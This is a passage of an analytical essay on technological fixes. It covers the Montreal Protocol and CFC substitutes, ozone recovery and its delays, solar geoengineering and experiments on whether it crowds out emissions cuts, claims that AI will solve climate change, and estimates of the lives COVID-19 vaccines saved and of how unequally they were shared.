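The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained them. In 1977 Congress passed a law that required regulators to act on ozone despite scientific uncertainty. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits much of the law's wording to Radford Byerly, a committee staff member. The United States banned most CFC spray cans the next year. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Finland also acted before any global agreement, mainly because their citizens were worried,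 according to Jehn (2026).

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because propane, butane and hand pumps were cheap alternatives. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s that growth had offset most of the fall in production.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by a third or more. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, so the negotiators relied on the general theory that CFCs deplete ozone.

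Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Governments have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the treaty, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

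### Bringing in the producers and the poorer countries

DuPont, the American company that led the CFC market, resisted regulation for more than a decade. As late as March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators in a letter that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts (quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*). Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

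The company also had commercial reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Najam adds that producers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa were starting to compete. A global limit on CFCs would hurt these newcomers more than the established firms, which had the expertise to switch quickly.

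The treaty gave other countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that didn't. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed out would lose export markets, and would lose more of them as more countries joined.

China and India still held out. Few of their citizens owned refrigerators, and both countries objected to paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to use a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching chemicals, starting with $160 million over three years and rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since ratified the treaty. In November 2026 its members agreed on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including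 $360 million in new money.

### Did the substitutes or the treaty come first?

Pielke (2012) argues that technology made the politics of the ozone treaty possible. His evidence is that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, as Dialogue Earth recounts. On this view, governments agreed to give up CFCs because they could see that it would not cost much. Pielke rejects each step of the usual account, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty, and industry then invented substitutes.

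In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025), the economist Eugenie Dugoua reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Montreal Protocol prompted almost all of the innovation in CFC substitutes. She compared research on the substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. In an earlier version of the paper, she reported that patents on substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% after the treaty, relative to that control group.

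The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different stages of development. HFC-134a was a promising molecule but still far from a product. It did not mix with the oil used in existing compressors, nobody had finished testing whether it was toxic, and it would cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced. DuPont cut back its research around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments created a market for them.

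So the known candidates made a treaty look affordable, which in turn made them worth developing. Each advance made the next political step easier, which is probably why governments could move from halving CFCs to abolishing them in under three years. Dugoua's figures can't show whether governments would have signed in 1987 if chemists had had no candidates, and Pielke's dates don't explain why a chemical patented in 1980 stayed off the market for a decade. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) was probably right to reject single-cause explanations, whether the cause is one company's profits or agreement among scientists.

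This history counts against a purely technical account of the success, because the substitute's owner left it unused until governments acted. The history also gives little support to the claim that technical fixes crowd out political effort. Governments did more as the substitutes improved, and there was hardly any campaigning for fewer refrigerators that the substitutes could have displaced.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

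Scientists assess the ozone layer every four years for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

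The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. When it was at its worst, the atmosphere over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. An unusually strong polar vortex enlarged it, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

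Recovery may come later than these dates because the treaty still lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the feedstocks escapes. Negotiators had assumed that use would decline and that only 0.5% would escape. At current rates, this would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). That date is much later than the assessment's 2040, probably because it is for the return of chlorine and bromine, rather than ozone itself, to 1980 levels.

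The treaty also does not cover dichloromethane, a common solvent. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that emissions at their 2019 level would delay the Antarctic recovery by about five years compared with no emissions. These delays to the recovery are serious, but they are all far less severe than the collapse that Newman's team simulated.

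### Substitutes that warm the climate

The substitutes themselves give more support to the critics' prediction that a danger will return in another form. Industry first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone but much less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. The table compares a common example from each generation, with its warming effect per kilogram over a century.

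| Example | Damage to ozone | Warming compared with carbon dioxide | Limits under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | High | Over 10,000 times | Production ended in 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 elsewhere |
| HCFC-22 | About a twentieth of that of CFC-12 | Nearly 2,000 times | Production for most uses ended in 2020 in industrial countries and ends in 2030 elsewhere |
| HFC-134a | None | About 1,500 times | Cuts of 80–85% between 2036 and 2047 |
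| HFO-1234yf | None | Less than 5 times | None |

By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year because the older chemicals were being phased out and demand for cooling was rising. That October, governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs as well, although they do not harm ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the change, and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

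The table also shows that CFCs warm the climate far more than HFCs do, so the switch reduced both ozone depletion and warming for each kilogram used. "The problem moved" is therefore too simple a summary. HFCs became a serious problem because the world was on course to use so much of them. Critics say a substitute leaves social causes alone, and they have a point about the growing demand for cooling. One of the newest refrigerants, HFO-1234yf, raises another concern because it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water for a very long time and whose effects scientists are still debating.

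The Ozone Secretariat now accepts part of this argument. In its anniversary note, it says that swapping refrigerants cannot be the only approach when demand for cooling is growing so fast. It also recommends better building design, shade, fans and more efficient machines. It still aims to provide more people with cooling, but with less energy and fewer harmful gases.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC production should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Someone was probably making it again. A second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the extra emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, posing as buyers, met foam manufacturers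 who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

The damage to ozone was probably very small. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* modelled a worse case in which most of the illegal CFC-11 was still trapped in new foam and production took ten years to stop. Even that delayed the ozone hole's recovery by only about two years.

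The episode shows that the old incentive remained, because manufacturers turned to a cheaper chemical as soon as they thought nobody was monitoring them, even though a good substitute existed. Measurement followed by political pressure stopped them, but the measurement depended partly on luck, because the two stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such coverage. Observers also find more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than governments report emitting, yet at their meeting in November 2026 the treaty's members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The existing network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

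### Why it worked, and how rare the conditions were

The ozone layer is recovering even though people buy more refrigerators and air conditioners than ever and the companies that make refrigerants still work for profit. A critic in 1987 would therefore have been wrong to say that ozone loss would continue until consumer society changed. Giving priority to that change would also have been hard to defend, because it would have taken far longer than replacing CFCs and demanded the most from people in China and India who did not yet own a refrigerator. But the substitutes needed laws, trade restrictions, subsidies and inspectors to spread, so their success gives little support to Weinberg's hope of getting around politics.

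Several conditions helped, and few other global dangers have all of them. The substitutes did the same job in much the same machines, so they largely meet Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for a successful fix. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, which kept the negotiations manageable. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up without risking its survival, and it expected to profit from the substitutes. Governments could also enforce the treaty by restricting trade in ordinary goods, at little cost to themselves.

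Self-interest made it unusually easy for the United States to support cutting CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would benefit Americans dozens of times more than they cost, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had no reason to wait for other countries, which is seldom true of a shared danger. DeSombre (2000) calls the treaty "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, and its unusual circumstances are a reason to be cautious about using it as a model.

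## Climate change: reflecting sunlight and relying on AI

Solar panels and wind turbines address the source of climate change by replacing coal and gas, much as CFC substitutes addressed the source of ozone loss. Reflecting sunlight back into space, called solar geoengineering or solar radiation modification, would cool the planet even if people burned just as much fuel. It comes close to Weinberg's definition of a technological fix, and it is the fix that researchers have tested most directly for crowding out other efforts.

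### How particles would cool the planet

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into fine droplets that reflected sunlight, and the following year the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. The most studied form of solar geoengineering would imitate this effect. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up, above the rain that washes particles out of the lower air within days. The particles would stay up for about a year, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

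The Earth already reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight. Reflecting another 1% would lower the temperature by about 1°C, which is most of the warming so far, according to SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a non-profit's guide to reflecting sunlight. That much cooling would take hundreds of jets, each flying hundreds of times a year. Wake Smith of Yale University estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year, which is around 1% of what the world now invests in clean energy.

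Reflecting sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from building up. It would also not stop the oceans from absorbing about a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit, which makes them more acidic and harms corals and shellfish. Rainfall would not return to its old level either. For each degree of temperature change, reflective particles reduce evaporation more than carbon dioxide increases it, so a world brought back to its old temperature would be somewhat drier than before. Sulphate particles would also slow the recovery of the ozone layer, because chlorine reacts on them much as it does on the clouds over Antarctica. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded in *Solar radiation modification* (2025) that these methods could only mask the effects of warming.

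### The danger of stopping

Suppose a war or an economic collapse grounds the aircraft while the particles are offsetting 1°C of warming. The particles would fall out of the sky within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would stay, and most of the offset warming would return within a decade or two. At today's rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade, 1°C of warming takes about forty years. Farmers and cities would have to cope with most of it in half that time or less.

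Solar geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that governments could make such a shock unlikely by keeping spare aircraft in several countries. The particles fall slowly enough that someone would have months to resume the flights, and every country that would suffer from the rebound has a reason to help. This argument is convincing for a short interruption, but less so over the whole period for which the flights might have to continue.

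Supporters usually present the particles as a stopgap. In the plan that SRM360 illustrates, emissions cuts halt further warming, people slowly remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the particles hold the temperature down in the meantime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. Lowering the temperature by half a degree would therefore mean removing about 1,100 billion tonnes. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by growing forests. At 10 billion tonnes a year, the removal would take about 110 years, plus the time needed to stop emitting.

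Weinberg defended fixes on the grounds that they buy time, but somebody would have to keep paying for this one for more than a century. If emissions continued, the aircraft would also have to carry more material each year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign policy think tank, warned that geoengineering could leave people dependent on it for centuries.

### Who would set the temperature

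Any country that deployed the particles would change the climate of all the others, and they don't all want the same temperature. A government in a hot country might want far more cooling than one at Siberia's latitudes. The effects would also be uneven. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power* that climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. If the monsoon failed the year after the flights began, scientists could not quickly establish whether the particles were the cause, and a government with hungry citizens would be unlikely to wait for their answer. Solar geoengineering therefore does badly on Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule, that people must be able to judge a fix by fairly uncontroversial criteria.

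Because the flights are cheap, the country that wants the most cooling could impose it on everyone. Economists call such a country a "free driver". Other countries might retaliate by warming the planet again, for example by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. Researchers at the London School of Economics used a game-theoretic model to study whether this threat would push countries towards a treaty. Countries in the model might deploy the particles together, agree not to deploy them, or waste money cancelling out each other's efforts, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures were.

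Getting governments to agree is a more serious problem than a lone country or billionaire acting in secret. Research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) concluded that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature, and satellites could detect the particles before they had much effect on the climate. Governments have proposed two resolutions on reflecting sunlight at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. According to PreventionWeb, one draft began as a request for an expert group to study benefits and risks, and its sponsors withdrew it for lack of consensus.

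### Experiments on crowding out

Critics fear that people will do less to cut emissions once they know that particles could cool the planet. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* with a game played for real money. They put 120 students at an American university into groups of three and reshuffled the groups after each of the 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 100 units of game money and could invest any part of it in reducing the damage from a disaster that threatened the whole group.

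From the sixth round, 57 of the players could each also deploy geoengineering for free after seeing how much their group had invested. It could not prevent all the damage, and too much was as unwelcome as too little. Players preferred different amounts, but the group got the highest level that any one player chose.

In the first five rounds, players with and without geoengineering both invested about 48 units on average. The average then fell to 32.6 units for those without it, but only to 41 for those with it. The option mainly slowed the decline in investment that is usual in such games. Groups also deployed about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, mostly because of the player who wanted the most. Cherry and colleagues suggest that the other players may have invested more because they feared this overuse, since deeper emissions cuts left less reason to deploy geoengineering.

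If fear explains the result, the effect should be weaker when the technology is safer. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) supports this with a later game, played in groups of four, in which geoengineering either worked perfectly or cost everyone all the money they had left. Players invested more in emissions cuts when the chance of failure was 50% or higher, but not significantly more when it was 10%. The reassuring results from these games may therefore not apply to a technology the public has come to trust.

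In a game from a 2022 paper by Andrews, Delton and Kline, some players were citizens, who paid to prevent a climate disaster, and others were policymakers, who decided whether to use geoengineering. The citizens did not pay less when geoengineering was available. But the policymakers expected them to, and some therefore held it back, even though using it would have left their group better off. However, geoengineering in this game could fail but never cause harm, so caution had no benefits.

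Games that show how people respond to incentives provide little evidence of how they react to news. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, studied 2,284 Americans who thought they were answering questions about current topics. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing, then a third on solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism, depending on their group. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity and click on links to real petitions. They also stated their views on a carbon tax and whether they planned to reduce their own emissions.

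Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference to any of these. Of those who read about it, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who read about racism. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than five percentage points, but not a smaller one. A fall of two points would fit the data, and because so few people gave, it would mean losing about one donor in seven.

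In a secondary result less favorable to geoengineering, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found that people who read about ordinary emissions cuts were more inclined to reduce their own emissions (an average score of 3.45 out of 5) than people who read about geoengineering (3.25). They do not count this as crowding out, because the geoengineering group scored about the same as the group that read about racism. But the difference could matter if news about geoengineering replaced news about cutting emissions. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

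A much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, also found little effect in either direction. Messages about reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide mostly had about the same effect as ordinary climate messages on people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings. Some smaller studies have found that reading about geoengineering reduces support for emissions cuts, while others have found that it increases support. Together, the experiments make a large effect on ordinary people unlikely, at least when they first hear of the idea.

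### Governments and fossil fuel companies

The strongest form of the worry is about people who were not in these experiments. An oil company does not need to change public opinion if it can give a few ministers a respectable reason to delay cutting emissions. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, calls crowding out "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it, though he still supports research. Hour-long experiments also reveal little about how an argument might develop over decades of lobbying. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their results may not apply to decision-makers, but point out that many politicians must answer to voters.

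In 2009 the Royal Society gave Britain's leaders a detailed report on geoengineering and recommended £100 million for research. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker note in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* that British emissions then fell by more than 30% in about a decade, and that Parliament made net zero a legal target in 2019. This shows that a government can know about geoengineering and still cut emissions. It doesn't show whether Britain would have cut more without the report, and ministers could hardly have relied on geoengineering, since the technology did not exist.

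Carbon removal gives the critics a better example. In 2023 Vicki Hollub, the chief executive of the oil company Occidental, told an industry conference that machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would give her industry a licence to operate for another 60 to 80 years. Her remark shows a motive for using a technical fix to keep producing oil, but we can't tell from it how much oil would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Even the motive is hard to document for solar geoengineering. SRM360 found no fossil fuel money in the research funding it traced, although it could not identify the source of about $1 million.

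The closest historical parallel is adaptation, preparing for a hotter climate with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. In the early 1990s many environmentalists avoided discussing it because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a kind of laziness, though he later said he had been wrong. Governments gave adaptation a formal place in the 2015 Paris Agreement, the same treaty in which nearly all of them promised to limit emissions.

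The two kinds of effort can therefore grow together, but the precedent is limited evidence. As SRM360 points out, nobody can know how far emissions would have fallen if adaptation had stayed off the agenda. Adaptation also never became large enough to be a tempting substitute for cutting emissions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that developing countries received $26 billion in international public finance for adaptation in 2023, less than a tenth of what they will need each year by 2035. The earlier reluctance to put adaptation on the agenda probably also did harm, because poor countries that had done little to cause the warming needed protection from it anyway.

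### A ban or more research

In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would not fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. More than 600 academics now support the idea, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*, and African environment ministers called for such an agreement in 2025. Yet in surveys, people in poorer regions are slightly more open to the technology than people in richer ones, though also more worried that it would undermine emissions cuts.

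The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises a November 2026 journal article that makes the legal case for a ban. Its lead author, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, and her colleagues argue that more research can't resolve problems such as who has the power to decide, because these aren't gaps in knowledge. They add that no small test can show what the particles would do to the whole climate, and that a full-scale test would impose the risks it was meant to measure.

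Bodansky and Parker reply that ignorance is more dangerous. They cite a proposal to fertilise the ocean with iron, so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and sink. Opponents feared that field trials would lead to deployment, but more than a dozen trials cast doubt on the method, and policymakers lost interest. Without those trials, a desperate government might have tried it on a large scale. The example shows that research can lead policymakers to drop a bad idea, but, as Bodansky and Parker acknowledge, it does not show what happens when the results are encouraging.

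Private companies have complicated this argument. The Israeli-American startup Stardust Solutions raised $60 million in October 2025, the most yet for a company of its kind (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*). With few rules in place, it published its own in April 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). A month later it revealed that its particles are silica spheres half a micron wide. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said in E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that the company had set out to prove the technology "safe, practical, and controllable". Its investors will profit only if governments buy the technology, which makes them a new group with an interest in deployment.

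UNEP concluded in May 2026 that solar geoengineering is not a viable response to climate change, but favoured continued research under international oversight. Interest has grown anyway. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a summit in Reykjavik in October that more than 250 people attended. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised it, said the existing approach to climate change could no longer lead to a safe future, and called Donald Trump's second election a nail in the coffin.

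Geoengineering has gained attention largely because emissions cuts fell short, so its rise alongside weak climate policy is not evidence that it weakened the policy, though it could still do so from now on. In September 2026 the UN said the world would miss its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, as Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot* (2026) reported. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November without its main decision, after countries objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels.

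### Will AI solve climate change?

Some technology leaders now expect AI to fix climate change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that with AI, triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the same year that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Schmidt's remark is a clear example of crowding out, because he used an expected fix as a reason not to limit a source of emissions. The geoengineering experiments did not test whether promises about AI have this effect on the public.

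The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that if companies widely adopted existing AI applications, they could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 5% of emissions from energy. These applications include software that runs factories, buildings and transport more efficiently. The IEA warned that nothing currently ensured this wide adoption, and that people might use some of the savings to consume more.

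Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World, and the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. At today's world average of roughly 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating 1,000 terawatt-hours would emit about 450 million tonnes. The possible savings are about three times as large. But electricity demand is already growing, while the savings depend on decisions that thousands of companies have not yet made. Many of the applications also need only small, specialised models, so their benefits do not justify every new data centre.

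The companies that promote AI as a climate remedy are emitting more. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company used more efficient equipment and bought renewable energy. Competition to build AI explains the increase better than complacency about the climate does.

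The IEA's figure leaves out discoveries, and AI has become much more capable since the agency published it. A far better battery or a cheap way to make steel without coal would reduce emissions more than efficiency gains would. Solar power shows both the potential and the limits of such progress. The price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and solar is now the cheapest new source of electricity in much of the world, yet global carbon dioxide emissions were still at a record high in 2024.

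Permitting and grid connection often delay clean energy projects that engineers already know how to build. At the end of 2024, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts of capacity were waiting to connect to American grids. That is nearly twice the capacity of all the country's existing power plants, though developers will abandon many of these projects. SunZia, a power line built to carry wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years in planning and permitting. AI can speed up some of this work, and the largest American grid operator already uses Google's software to process connection requests. But AI can't resolve disputes over who should pay for a power line or whose land it should cross.

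Better technology also creates losers, who resist it. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology more than a decade ago, warned that shifting from regulation to innovation would not remove the politics, because clean energy can succeed only if people use less coal and oil. It was right about the trade disputes that followed, but too sceptical of large subsidies for existing technologies. Those subsidies, which were political decisions, helped to make solar power cheap.

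Fossil fuel companies can also use AI. In 2019 Microsoft announced that its cloud and data tools could help ExxonMobil raise production in Texas and New Mexico by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

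## Pandemics: vaccines, animal origins and public trust

Reflecting sunlight is still mostly a proposal, but billions of people have received a COVID-19 vaccine. Vaccines fit Weinberg's idea of a technological fix unusually well, because they protect people without requiring them to change much about how they live. Most pandemics begin with spillover, when a virus passes from animals to people. Land clearing, the wildlife trade and intensive farming all make spillover more likely, and vaccines don't address any of these causes. Critics also point to unequal access to medicine and distrust of governments and neighbours, which affect how many people die once an outbreak has started.

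### Vaccines, early warning and cleaner air

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and a British hospital gave the first dose of vaccine outside a trial on 8 December that year. Some of the first vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. It prompts the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus. To adapt such a vaccine to another virus, developers mostly need to change the mRNA sequence. Several governments now back the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

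Early detection would let that work start sooner. Laboratories can find an outbreak by testing sewage for the virus that infected people shed, sometimes before many patients have reached a hospital. Cleaner air would slow the spread in the meantime. Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill almost any kind of airborne germ, so building owners can install them before anyone knows which virus is coming. They resemble the clean water supplies that ended cholera in rich cities, but no country has installed enough of them to show what they would do in a pandemic.

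### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved depend on assumptions about what would have happened without them. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the virus's spread to deaths in 185 countries, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Because many countries missed or misrecorded deaths, they also made an estimate using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That estimate was 19.8 million deaths prevented, or 63% of the excess deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year.

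Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccination saved only 2.5 million lives over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 1.1 million of these lives were saved before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, roughly the period that Watson's team studied. The two estimates for that period differ more than tenfold.

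For each age group, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the lives saved by multiplying the number of vaccinated people by the share who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, the share of those who would have died, and the proportion of deaths that the vaccine prevents. The result depends heavily on how many people would have caught the virus. Suppose a million people in their seventies are vaccinated, the virus kills 3% of those it infects, and the vaccine prevents 75% of deaths. Vaccination then saves 4,500 lives if 20% of them would have caught the virus without it, and 18,000 if 80% would have.

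For the months before Omicron, Ioannidis and colleagues assumed 20%. Watson and colleagues assumed that, without vaccines, people would have mixed exactly as much as they really did. But many rich countries reopened in 2021 because they had vaccinated most adults. In the model, they reopen without that protection and huge numbers of people die. Real governments would probably have kept restrictions in place, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no good way to predict how people would have behaved.

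Ioannidis and colleagues also think the earlier study by Watson's team overestimated how deadly the virus was for old people and how well the vaccines worked, partly because it used short-term measurements of protection that later faded. Watson's team also counted unvaccinated people who escaped infection because vaccination slowed the spread, but they make up only about a fifth of the total.

The high figure therefore overestimates how many more people would have died without a vaccine, because it partly measures the freedom to reopen. Reopening was risk compensation on a national scale, and it was much of what people wanted from the vaccine. The low figure relies on a few round numbers, and when Ioannidis and colleagues varied two of them together, the range widened to between 1 and 6 million. A third study, described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first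 8 months*, covered 141 countries and found more than twice as many deaths prevented in eight months as Ioannidis's team found in the whole period before Omicron. A few million in the first year seems more likely than one million or twenty. Even the low estimate implies one life saved for every 5,400 doses, according to HealthDay (2025), and few medical measures have saved millions of lives so quickly.

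### Who got the protection

Link and Phelan's theory of fundamental causes holds that some social conditions keep producing harm by new routes. It predicts that people with money and power will get a new vaccine first, creating a gap in protection that did not exist when nobody had the vaccine. The table applies this prediction to groups of countries, using Watson and colleagues' estimates based on excess deaths. It counts deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021.

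| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated | Deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths per 10,000 without vaccines | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 21 | 87 | 76% |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 41 | 78 | 47% |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 29 | 51 | 43% |
| Low | 4% | 16 | 19 | 14% |

Within a year, people in high-income countries had received about fourteen times as many doses each as people in low-income ones. Each dose in high-income countries also prevented more deaths, partly because those countries had better access to the more effective mRNA vaccines. Together, these differences meant that vaccination prevented about 24 times as many deaths per person in the richest countries as in the poorest. The estimate for rich countries is probably too high, for the reasons already given, but halving it would still leave it twelve times the estimate for the poorest. Ioannidis and colleagues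 estimate that vaccines saved far fewer lives in total, but they also think most of the people saved lived in high-income countries, which have only 16% of the world's population.

The poorest countries had the fewest deaths per person both with and without vaccines, mainly because their populations are young and the virus mostly killed old people. This is not the pattern the theory might suggest, since the vaccine narrowed a gap in which rich countries had the higher death rates. Within countries, inequality existed before the vaccine. In England in the spring of 2020, people in the poorest areas were dying of COVID-19 at about twice the rate of people in the richest, after adjusting for age. Staying at home was the main protection then, and office workers could do it more easily than bus drivers. That fits the theory, which covers any means of protection, but it also shows that the vaccine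 did not create the inequality.

Governments had expected the problem. An international scheme called COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted 40% vaccinated in every country. But rich countries bought much of the early supply, some companies did not deliver the doses they owed, and other doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the 40% target everywhere would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths. This would have raised the number of deaths prevented by only 3% worldwide, but more than doubled it in low-income countries. In the study reported by CIDRAP, sharing doses equally across the 141 countries studied would have raised the number of deaths prevented by about a quarter, from 2.4 to 3.03 million.

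The theory therefore explains well who gets protected and how soon. Delay was especially harmful in this case because by the time doses reached many poorer countries, most of their people had already caught the virus. But the vaccine reduced deaths in every group of countries, so its unequal distribution is a reason to share doses faster, not to rely less on vaccines.

### Trust and preparedness

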